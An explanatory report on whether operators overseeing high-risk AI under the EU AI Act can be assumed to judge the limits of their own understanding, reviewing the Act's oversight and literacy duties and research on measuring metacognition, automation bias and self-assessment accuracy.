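# Can Human Overseers Be Assumed to Know the Limits of Their Own Judgement?

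## What oversight rules ask operators to know about themselves

Human oversight means that a person is able to watch an automated system, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it. Lawmakers have made it one of the main safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's central law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), entered into force on 1 August 2024 and requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Oversight works only if the person can tell when to step in. That depends on the system, on working conditions, and on how well people know the limits of their own understanding and judgement, which psychologists study separately from AI.

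One high-risk example on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page is a system that works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and in what amount, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. Suppose it recommends refusal because the applicant resigned from their last job. The case handler, who has the applicant's file and a queue of others, can accept the refusal, look further, or grant the benefit despite the recommendation.

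The caseworker is an operator, meaning a person who uses or supervises an automated system and can accept, reject or stop what it does. EU law mostly uses "operator" for the companies and public bodies behind a system. Recital 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is closer to the ordinary sense when it mentions a system "responsive to the human operator".

Metacognition is judging one's own knowledge, reasoning or performance, and acting on that judgement. Psychologists call the judging "monitoring" and the acting "regulation", which here has no legal meaning. Monitoring is when the caseworker reads the recommendation and feels unsure whether the applicant resigned. Regulation is when the caseworker responds by reopening the employer's letter, asking a colleague or overruling the system. Either can fail without the other. A caseworker may not feel doubt when they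 should, or may feel it and still approve the refusal because the queue is long.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants, so relying heavily on a very good system is not in itself a mistake. If a system is right in 95 cases out of 100, a caseworker who accepts all 100 recommendations will be right 95 times, and the five wrong acceptances may feel no different from the rest. This makes the bias hard for people to notice in themselves, and a rule that depends on their noticing it assumes a lot.

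### Three judgements about oneself

The caseworker has to make three judgements about themselves: whether they understand this system, whether this decision is right, and whether they are being swayed. Article 14 of the AI Act depends on all three. Paragraph 4, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to be supplied in a way that enables operators to do what points (a) to (e) list.

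Point (a) begins with the ability "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. The wording refers to the machine, but an operator's understanding of it is always partial, so the operator also needs some sense of what they don't understand. Suppose that the benefit system draws on an employment register that runs a month behind. A caseworker who is unaware of the delay can still ask about the data if they realise they don't know where it comes from, but they have no reason to ask if they mistake long familiarity with the screen for understanding.

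Whether a particular decision is right is a narrower question that arises with every file. Point (c) covers the ability "to correctly interpret" the output, using any available interpretation tools. The later part of point (a) is also relevant, since operators must be able to "duly monitor" the system's operation with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Neither clause mentions operators' confidence in their own reading, although a caseworker who misreads a risk score and is certain of the reading will not check it. Points (d) and (e) let operators act on a doubt by declining to use the system, disregarding, overriding or reversing its output, or halting the system with a stop button or something similar. In psychological terms, those two points concern regulation, and they are of little use to operators whose monitoring of their own judgement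 has not led them to doubt it.

Point (b) is the only one of the five that is explicitly about the operator's own mind. It requires that operators be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what the system produces, and it singles out systems that give people information or recommendations to decide on, as the benefit system does. To know whether the recommendation swayed them, the caseworker would have to know what they would have decided without it, and in this case they never see that. An appeal tribunal may later show that the refusal was wrong, but not whether the caseworker reached it by weighing the file or by deferring to the recommendation.

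The same person can also make one of these judgements well and another badly. A caseworker may know the system's weak points well and still rely on it too much. Another may follow the recommendation without thought and be right because the system was right. A third may correctly suspect that the recommendation has influenced them, then overcorrect and reject good advice. Evidence that people are good at one of these judgements is therefore not evidence about the others.

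Point (b) has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker one, the caseworker need only know that people in general tend to over-rely on automated advice, which a paragraph in a manual could convey. On the stronger one, the caseworker must notice the tendency in themselves while working. The text refers to "the possible tendency" without saying whose it is, but commentators attribute it to the overseers themselves. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises Article 14 as saying that oversight staff should remain aware of "their tendency for automation bias", and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, likewise take the duty to concern operators' awareness of their own susceptibility. The verb "remain" favours the stronger reading, since a single briefing hardly amounts to continuing awareness. The provision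 would also do the most good on this reading, because general knowledge of a bias helps the benefit applicant only if it changes how the caseworker handles the file.

### What providers and deployers owe

Article 14(4) imposes a duty on the provider, the body that develops an AI system or places it on the market. The provider must supply the system to the deployer, the body that uses it, in such a way that operators "are enabled", "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the five things in the list. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The wording does not require that operators actually be aware of anything. If the caseworker has had every warning and still drifts into approving whatever appears on the screen, that alone would not seem to put the provider in breach.

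Article 26, which binds deployers, comes closer to placing a demand on the person. Its second paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The benefit agency therefore cannot give the role to someone just because they are available. Authority and support matter particularly for metacognitive regulation, because a caseworker who doubts a refusal cannot act on that doubt without the power and time to overrule it. If the article covers self-monitoring at all, it would have to be as part of competence, but Article 26 neither defines that word nor prescribes a test for it. Paragraph 3 also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources.

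For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. A second verifier offers some protection even if the first is a poor judge of their own certainty. Article 14 requires a second verifier only for this kind of identification, so it does not require one for the benefit caseworker.

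Adding a caseworker's check is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification on the system's intended purpose. The guidelines are not final, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. Under the draft, human review can still count towards an exemption. A tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits can fall outside the high-risk class, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This exemption assumes that the case handler will check properly, but Article 14 does not apply to an exempt tool, so the provider has no duty under that article to make the case handler aware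 of over-reliance.

The AI Act's reference to automation bias was already in the Commission's draft of 21 April 2021, and Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain it. A European Parliament opinion that mentioned experiments warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals contain no such passage. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. They consider its short definition of the bias legally workable but scientifically simplified, and they also object to placing the awareness duty on providers alone.

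### Article 4 and the level that nobody must guarantee

Article 4, on AI literacy, has a much wider scope, covering providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to become aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. The article's original text, given in an earlier version of the European Commission's *Article 4* page, required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. It did not define "sufficient", but the word implied a threshold.

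That threshold, set by Article 4, began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the Commission proposed changes on 19 November of the same year, according to *Why AI literacy matters now*, an article by the certification company DNV. The proposal became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, taking account of their knowledge, experience and training and the setting in which they will use the system. A new sentence states that organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

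Recital 8 of the amending regulation gives the reasons for the change to Article 4. Stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every type of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The legislators thought AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal duties and penalties, and they gave the Commission and the member states a share of the work, such as offering training and publishing resources. The recital does not discuss whether individuals can reach a given level of literacy, so the change is not evidence either way about human ability.

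Guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, shows how much room the new wording leaves. According to its *AI literacy* page, Article 4 does not require standardised training, certification, an AI officer or regular advance checks by supervisory authorities. The regulator does warn that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results, and it recommends keeping records. Its suggested curriculum, which it describes as neither binding nor exhaustive, covers the basics of data and AI, the technical side of the organisation's own systems, and training for particular roles. It does not cover how well staff can assess their own judgement, so a caseworker could complete the course and learn a good deal about machine learning without getting better at telling when they are deferring to an AI system.

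### When the duties apply

The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it postponed both. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation in Annex I. For some of those products, the Commission may also limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where the product legislation already gives equivalent protection.

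A system on the market before its start date comes under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the benefit agency puts its system into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, its caseworkers could therefore be reviewing recommendations until August 2030 before anyone has to comply with Article 14.

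Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so standards bodies may in practice decide much of what "remain aware" means. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it.

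### The question

Providers must make self-awareness possible, and deployers must choose competent people, but none of the three articles requires a check that a particular operator can monitor themselves. Leaving this out is reasonable if deployers can count on almost anyone they would sensibly appoint to have the ability. Is there a level of self-monitoring that nearly every assigned operator reaches under the pressures of the job?

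A high average does not show that nearly every reviewer can tell when they are out of their depth or leaning on the system. Suppose an agency has 200 caseworkers, 180 of whom reliably notice this. The average is high, but if the other 20 handle as many files as their colleagues, one applicant in ten gets a reviewer who lacks the ability the safeguard relies on, and neither the applicant nor the reviewer is likely to know it.

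The word "level" makes sense here only if researchers can measure self-monitoring in individuals well enough to say who reaches it. "Assigned" restricts the question to the people deployers actually appoint, after any selection and training, and they may differ from laboratory volunteers. "On the job and under its pressures" means that performing well in a quiet room with a single file is not enough. The answer may also differ between understanding a system, judging a decision and noticing influence. If so, lawmakers could safely presume that operators have one of these abilities, but would have to require a test for another or find a safeguard that does not need it.

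## How metacognitive ability is measured and how far the scores can be trusted

Psychologists usually measure metacognition by giving a person a long series of decisions with known right answers and asking how confident they are that each decision is right, either as a probability or on a rating scale. Researchers then compare the ratings with the results. Of the caseworker's three judgements about themselves, this method covers only whether a particular decision is right.

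### Two operators with the same accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions average a 60% chance of rain and who is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough, whatever the answer. When people state their confidence as a probability, the bias is their average confidence minus the share of answers they got right.

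Suppose two operators, A and B, each review 100 recommendations from the benefit system and decide 80 correctly. A reports 80% confidence every time, while B is very confident about most decisions and doubtful about the rest.

| Operator | Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 95% | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| B | 55% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

A is perfectly calibrated. B's average confidence is 87% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55), so B is overconfident by 7 points. An agency that looked only at calibration would prefer A.

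The preference is hard to defend if the agency uses its operators' confidence to choose which decisions to recheck. If a colleague rechecks B's 20 low-confidence decisions, the recheck will cover 10 of B's 20 errors. A's confidence never varies, so the agency could only choose A's decisions at random, and rechecking 20 of them would catch four errors on average. Good calibration alone does not make a good overseer, because an overseer has to know when they are likely to be wrong as well as how often.

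B is better than A at metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) describes the usual way of scoring it, which applies the idea of hits and false alarms from signal detection research to the person's own answers. The type 2 hit rate (H2) is the share of right answers given with high confidence. The type 2 false-alarm rate (FA2) is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. The rates are called "type 2" because they concern the person's answers, whereas type 1 rates concern the outside world. B was highly confident on 70 of 80 right answers and 10 of 20 wrong ones, so B's H2 is 0.875 and FA2 is 0.5.

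With more than two levels of confidence, researchers work out both rates at every possible cut-off between "low" and "high", plot one against the other, and measure the area under the resulting curve. This is the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is AUC2. B's ratings allow only one cut-off, which reduces the calculation to

AUC2 = (1 + H2 − FA2) / 2 = (1 + 0.875 − 0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.69

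B's AUC2 is the chance that B was more confident about a randomly chosen right decision than about a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A's AUC2 is 0.5, no better than tossing a coin, and a perfect score would be 1.

The Brier score combines calibration and sensitivity in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *c*, which is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one:

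Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − c)²

Lower is better. A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.1425, so B comes out ahead despite being overconfident. Fleming and Lau show how to split the score into parts, which makes the reason visible:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of right answers. It reflects performance on the task and is 0.16 for both operators. C, the penalty for poor calibration, is the average squared gap between each level of stated confidence and the share of answers that were right at that level. It is 0 for A and 0.005 for B. R, or resolution, is the credit for sorting decisions into groups with different success rates. It is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. R is 0 for A and 0.0225 for B, which more than offsets B's penalty.

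The Brier score can also mislead. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who is right 60% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so the person's AUC2 is 1, but their Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 of someone with the same accuracy who always reports 60%. The first person is ideal for an agency that rechecks each operator's least confident decisions. If the agency instead rechecks every decision made with less than 75% confidence, it never checks this person's work. Similarly, a caseworker who is slightly less sure when wrong, but still sure enough to press "approve", has high sensitivity but doesn't benefit from it.

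### Separating self-knowledge from skill

AUC2 is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge because it also rises with skill at the task. People guess more often when a task is hard for them, and as Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, even a perfect judge of their own thinking cannot tell which guesses will be lucky. A new caseworker will therefore tend to have a lower AUC2 than an experienced one, even if both assess their own evidence equally well.

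To correct for this, researchers need a separate measure of skill, which they take from signal detection theory. Suppose a caseworker has to tell faulty recommendations from sound ones. Each file leaves some impression of how faulty the recommendation is. This impression is usually stronger for faulty recommendations, but some of them look fine and some sound ones look suspicious, so the impressions overlap. The measure *d′* ("d prime") is the distance between the average impressions of the two sets, in units of their spread (standard deviations). A caseworker with a *d′* of 0 cannot tell the sets apart at all.

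Researchers estimate *d′* from two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty recommendations that the caseworker rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that they reject by mistake. The function *z* turns each rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A caseworker who rejects 80% of the faulty recommendations and 20% of the sound ones has a *d′* of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. If the caseworker became stricter, both rates would rise but *d′* would stay roughly the same, because it measures the ability to tell faulty recommendations from sound ones separately from a general tendency to reject or approve.

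Meta-*d′* puts confidence on the same scale. It is the *d′* that an ideal judge of their own decisions would need in order to produce the pattern of confidence ratings that the person actually gave, and a computer program finds it by fitting a model to the ratings. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio of the two, which researchers also call the M-Ratio:

Metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

A value of 1 means that the person's confidence is as informative as their skill allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that the person loses 30% of the evidence behind their decisions when judging those decisions.

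If A and B make both kinds of mistake equally often and with the same spread of confidence, each has a *d′* of about 1.68. A's ratings carry no information, so A's efficiency is 0. B's ratings correspond to a meta-*d′* of about 2.15 and an efficiency of about 1.3. A value above 1 can arise when a caseload mixes easy and hard files, though it seems to imply the impossible, that B's confidence drew on more evidence than B's decisions did. Guggenmos points out that such a mix inflates the score, because people can be confident on the easy items and doubtful on the hard ones without monitoring their own thinking very closely. In a laboratory this is contamination, but a benefit agency might value a caseworker's ability to recognise hard files.

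The agency also has reason to care about uncorrected sensitivity. A caseworker with little skill and an efficiency of 1 is making the most of poor evidence, but will still feel confident about many of their wrong decisions. When an operator's doubts are uninformative, efficiency helps to show whether the cause is weak self-monitoring or weak understanding of the work.

### Seventeen measures under test

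Researchers used these measures for years without much evidence on how well they perform. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) applied the same tests to 17 of them, using six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. Five were uncorrected measures: meta-*d′*, AUC2, two kinds of correlation between confidence and accuracy (gamma and phi), and the difference between average confidence on right and wrong answers. Each of the five also had two corrected versions, one dividing the score by the value signal detection theory predicts from the person's performance and the other subtracting that value. The other two, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, come from mathematical models of how people form confidence.

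Rahnev first checked validity by altering the confidence ratings in two of the datasets. For 2%, 4% or 6% of the decisions, Rahnev lowered confidence by a point where the person had been right and raised it by a point where they had been wrong. Any valid measure should fall when confidence becomes less informative, and all 17 did. In the larger dataset, average meta-*d′* dropped from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 as more ratings were altered. This shows validity only in a narrow sense, because it doesn't test whether someone who scores well on a laboratory task would also oversee a benefit system well.

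In three datasets, all five uncorrected scores rose steeply when the task got easier. Dividing by the score predicted from task performance removed most of this effect, though the results then fell slightly as the task got easier. Subtracting the prediction made them fall more clearly. Average confidence also affected the scores. Fleming and Lau had described AUC2 as free of bias in theory, but when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident, AUC2 rose by about half a standard deviation on average, and efficiency rose by about half as much. No measure clearly beat efficiency across all the tests, and Rahnev recommends it as the default, but warns against assuming that values below 1 show lost evidence or that values above 1 show extra evidence.

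Rahnev then measured reliability in two ways. Split-half reliability compares a person's score on odd-numbered decisions with their score on even-numbered ones. Across three datasets, it averaged 0.42 with 50 decisions, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200. Test-retest reliability, the correlation between scores on different occasions, was far lower. Rahnev could calculate it for only one dataset, in which 70 people working online judged whether a grid of 49 letters contained more Xs or more Os, making 500 judgements on each of six days.

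Even with 400 decisions a day, 12 of the 17 measures had a test-retest reliability below 0.5. The reliability of the efficiency measure rose from 0.16 with 50 decisions to 0.23 with 100, 0.29 with 200 and 0.42 with 400. The five uncorrected measures were more reliable, and the best of them, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, reached 0.75.

That advantage may reflect skill at the task more than self-knowledge. The uncorrected scores all rise with skill, and skill was stable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.84 for *d′*. Someone who is good at the task with Xs and Os on one day is still good at it a few days later, and this alone would keep their AUC2 high on both days. Rahnev suggests that if everyone performed the task equally well, the uncorrected measures might be as unreliable as the other measures.

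One dataset is weak support for a general conclusion, and Rahnev asks for replication. The earlier results Rahnev cites are mixed. One study of 25 people also found low test-retest reliability for efficiency, while the developers of meta-uncertainty reported high reliability for their measure. All six datasets used simple visual tasks with two possible answers, so the figures could be better or worse for a task like reading a case file.

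The high split-half figures are also in some doubt. Guggenmos analysed data on 6,912 people from the same database and found that efficiency scores from two halves of a person's data correlated at 0.6 or less when each half had fewer than 400 decisions. Rahnev attributes the difference to Guggenmos including many experiments that mixed several conditions, whereas Rahnev analysed one condition at a time. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* (Fox, McDonogh and colleagues, 2024), 52 people played a short smartphone game and did a longer version of the same kind of task. The split-half correlation for efficiency was 0.04 in the game, with 40 decisions in each half, and 0.25 in the longer task, with 105. Casework mixes easy and hard files, so an employer might well get figures closer to these lower ones than to Rahnev's.

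Metacognitive bias is much easier to measure reliably. In Rahnev's analysis, average confidence had a test-retest reliability above 0.86 regardless of how many decisions were averaged. Fox and colleagues found a reliability of 0.86 among 110 volunteers who played their 100-decision game twice, typically two days apart. A short test can therefore identify a habitually confident person quite well, but it cannot show which of that person's decisions should be checked.

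### What a reliability of 0.5 means for one person

Suppose a caseworker takes a test with a reliability of 0.5 and scores one standard deviation above the average, ahead of about 84% of their colleagues. The best prediction for their next score is only half a standard deviation above the average. If scores follow a normal curve, the 95% range around that prediction is wide, from about the 12th percentile to the 99th.

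If the agency with 200 caseworkers tested everyone and removed the 20 with the lowest scores from oversight, only six or seven of those 20 would be in the bottom 20 again on a second test. The other 13 or 14 would have lost the role because of a result that the second test did not confirm.

Averaging each caseworker's scores from four sessions on different days would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, provided that day-to-day fluctuations in the scores are unrelated to each other. At 400 decisions a session, this would require 1,600 decisions from each caseworker.

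### Asking people how self-aware they are

A questionnaire would be far easier to administer, but people need good self-knowledge to answer it accurately. It might ask staff how strongly they agree that they know when they are performing well, or that they are realistic about their abilities. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, write that such questionnaires "presuppose the metacognitive awareness of mental function that they seek to measure". In their example, a person with a good memory and accurate self-knowledge will report a good memory, but so may someone with a poor memory who has not noticed.

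*Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (Double, 2025) tested how closely questionnaire answers agree with task scores. Double wrote 64 statements, gave them to 300 people, and kept the eight that worked best as a scale, including "I tend to be accurate in my self-assessments". In a second study, 179 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and solved 12 abstract reasoning puzzles. All of them rated their confidence on the dot task, and 87 also rated it on the puzzles. About four weeks later, they filled in the questionnaire.

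People answered the questionnaire's items consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was 0.86), which made it good by the usual standards, but its scores had no detectable relation to meta-*d′* or efficiency. The total score correlated negatively with several simpler measures of sensitivity (between about −0.15 and −0.28), so people who thought themselves better at monitoring tended to do slightly worse on those measures. These people were also more confident on the dot task and did somewhat worse on both tasks. An agency that chose its overseers with a questionnaire like this might select for confidence.

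The lack of a correlation between questionnaire scores and metacognitive efficiency is weak evidence on its own. The dot task had 108 decisions, and Rahnev found a test-retest reliability of only 0.23 at about that number. If Double's scores were equally noisy, a true correlation of 0.3 would have shown up as roughly 0.13, which could easily go undetected in a study of 179 people. Noise is a weaker explanation for the negative correlations, because it mostly pulls results towards zero. A mismatch in subject matter might partly explain them. Double notes that people may have been thinking of their work or studies, rather than dots, when they answered general statements about themselves. Double also cites slightly more favourable evidence for questionnaires, from a meta-analysis of 23 studies. It found an average correlation of 0.22 between questionnaires and measures taken during a task, some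 of which recorded people thinking aloud. Even with a correlation of 0.22, questionnaire scores account for only about 5% of the differences in task scores.

Comparing a single self-rating with actual results does not show how well someone can recognise their own errors. If a caseworker rates their own judgement at nine out of ten and gets a third of their files wrong, the gap could come from a habit of giving high ratings or from an inability to see their errors. Fleming and Lau argue that distinguishing the two requires ratings on many separate decisions.

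### Certifying individuals and comparing groups

An agency that wanted to certify individual operators would therefore have to test them on a long task. Rahnev recommends at least 400 decisions per person for research on differences between people. Each decision needs a known right answer, which real benefit cases often lack unless someone appeals. Accurate operators are also harder to score. An operator who is right 95% of the time makes only 20 errors in 400 decisions, and their type 2 false-alarm rate would depend entirely on those 20. Rahnev excluded people who were right more than 95% of the time because their scores can be unstable. An assessor could address the shortage of errors by adding known mistakes to the caseload.

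The reliability of the scores also depends on the design of the test. In simulations by Guggenmos, efficiency scores from two sessions of 250 decisions correlated at only 0.2 when accuracy was 60%, and Guggenmos recommends aiming for accuracy of about 80%. In the real experiments, split-half correlations averaged 0.83 where people gave their decision and confidence in a single response and 0.51 where they gave them separately, though the experiments may have differed in other ways. Better design could make certification depend less on chance, but it would not establish a pass mark, because none of these studies links a particular AUC2 or efficiency score to adequate oversight.

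Comparing groups is more practical, because fluctuations in individual scores largely cancel out in an average. To detect a given true difference between trained and untrained caseworkers, researchers using a measure with a reliability of 0.5 need about twice as many people as they would with a perfectly reliable one, which is often feasible. Studies that compare the same people under two conditions, such as rested and tired, can use less reliable scores because, as Rahnev points out, they need precise measurement but not stable differences between people. In either design, researchers have to keep task difficulty equal or correct for it, because people given easier files will look more self-aware.

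It is harder to establish whether nearly every operator reaches a given level than to establish a difference between averages. Suppose that 20 of 200 caseworkers fall below some minimum on a test with a reliability of 0.5. Only about seven would have a long-run average below it. If the rest of the variation is measurement error, the agency has about seven weak self-monitors and has wrongly suspected many others. If people's self-monitoring really changes from day to day, about 20 caseworkers are below the minimum on any given day, and mostly not the same 20. An applicant's caseworker may then be below the minimum on the day of the decision, despite usually being above it. Rahnev's results favour real change, since scores were consistent within a session but inconsistent between days, whereas the lower split-half figures in Guggenmos and in Fox and colleagues leave more room for measurement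 error.

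## Experiments on how well people judge their own knowledge and performance

Researchers can seldom measure one person's self-knowledge reliably, but averages over a few hundred people are reliable enough to show which mistakes are common. One of the best documented is misjudging how well one understands the way things work, which is relevant to Article 14's aim that operators understand a system's capacities and limitations.

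### Understanding how things work

People tend to think they understand how everyday things work in more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

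People rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. Other researchers have since found the same overestimate in children and in experts. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again in three studies with 607 people. It also found that power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this particular overestimate.

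The benefit caseworker knows the procedure well: open the file, read the recommendation, and approve or overrule it. But the caseworker may never have had to explain the mechanism, which is how the system turns an employment record into a recommendation. If asked "do you understand this system?", the caseworker could confidently answer yes while thinking only of the procedure.

Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested whether people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. They asked 329 students to rate how well they understood the workings of 41 devices, including a car, a stapler and a desk fan. Half of the students saw photographs of whole devices, and half saw the same devices with their parts exposed. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed parts, and ratings were higher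 for the whole device in 40 of the 41 cases. Students were assigned to the groups at random, so a real difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. A second experiment replaced the photographs with true-or-false questions and gave no feedback on the answers. Students who answered questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than those who answered questions about use.

Most decision software is closer to the photograph of the whole device, since the screen shows a recommendation but little of what produced it. Merely watching a task can also make people overconfident. Zemla and Corral describe an earlier study in which people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

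The drop in ratings after an explanation is an imperfect measure of the illusion, however. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three online experiments in which a total of 831 people rated their understanding of six items, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. People who had tried to explain one device also lowered their ratings for the others. In the third experiment, this happened even across subject areas, so someone who had struggled to explain a zip might then claim to know less about how snow forms. Two of the experiments included a control group that copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. People in the control groups also lowered their ratings, and in the first of those two experiments their drop was half as large as that of people who had explained something.

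Part of the usual drop therefore comes from asking people twice, and studies without a control group overstate the effect of explaining. The drop also spreads to unrelated items, so it is doubtful that people are discovering which parts they don't know. They may be feeling less knowledgeable in general. A caseworker who notices a specific gap can ask a question that someone can answer, but one who loses confidence in general could doubt sound recommendations along with faulty ones.

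### Rating one's own ability

Self-ratings of ability are easier to check than self-ratings of understanding, because researchers can compare a rating of ability with a test score. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of such comparisons, in areas such as academic work and sport. The average correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.29, and the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. People rated themselves more accurately when the ability was specific rather than broad, and when the task was familiar, simple or objectively scored.

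A correlation of 0.29 means that self-ratings account for about 8% of the variation in people's performance. An agency that asked its caseworkers how good they were at their job would learn little about which of them were good at it, though it might learn somewhat more by asking about one familiar type of case.

A correlation does not show whether people rate themselves too high. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and unaware of it*, tested students on logic, grammar and humour and asked them how they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd, while the best students tended to place themselves a little too low. This pattern is now widely known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, summarises Kruger and Dunning's explanation that doing a task well and recognising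 good performance require the same skills, so people who lack those skills cannot tell that they lack them.

If that were right, it would be a problem for oversight, because the operators who most need to doubt their judgement would be the least able to do so. But two more ordinary causes can produce much of the same pattern. One is regression to the mean. A low test score partly reflects bad luck with the questions, which doesn't affect the person's view of their own ability, so that view will usually be less extreme than the score. The other is the better-than-average effect, a general tendency for people to rate themselves above others.

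These two causes alone can produce a pattern close to what Kruger and Dunning found, even if everyone has the same limited insight into their own ability. Suppose that self-ratings and test scores both follow a normal curve and correlate at 0.29. The bottom quarter on the test averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, at about the 10th percentile. Their average self-rating will be only 0.29 × 1.27 = 0.37 standard deviations below the mean, or about the 36th percentile. If everyone then rates themselves half a standard deviation too high, the bottom quarter's average self-rating rises to about the 55th percentile. The top quarter, whose test scores average about the 90th percentile, rates itself at about the 81st.

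*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how scientists misjudge what they know, accepts that regression explains part of the effect and notes that researchers still dispute how much. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tried to separate the causes with a statistical model. They applied it to an earlier dataset in which 3,543 people had solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools, without help. The model treats a person's test score as a noisy sign of their underlying skill, which keeps luck on the test from creating the pattern by itself. It then predicts the share of problems that the person will think they got right:

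Expected self-estimate = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill, b is the group's general bias and σ is what Fernandes and colleagues call metacognitive noise. Φ is the inverse of *z* and turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. If σ is 1, bias alone explains the errors. If σ is above 1, self-estimates bunch towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves and strong ones overestimate themselves less, or even underestimate themselves.

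For the people who worked without help, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. With those values, someone who gets 30% of the problems right will think they got about 43%, and someone who gets 80% right will think they got about 73%. The pattern therefore remains after correcting for luck. But the model uses a single σ for the whole group, so it cannot show that weak performers judge themselves less accurately than strong ones.

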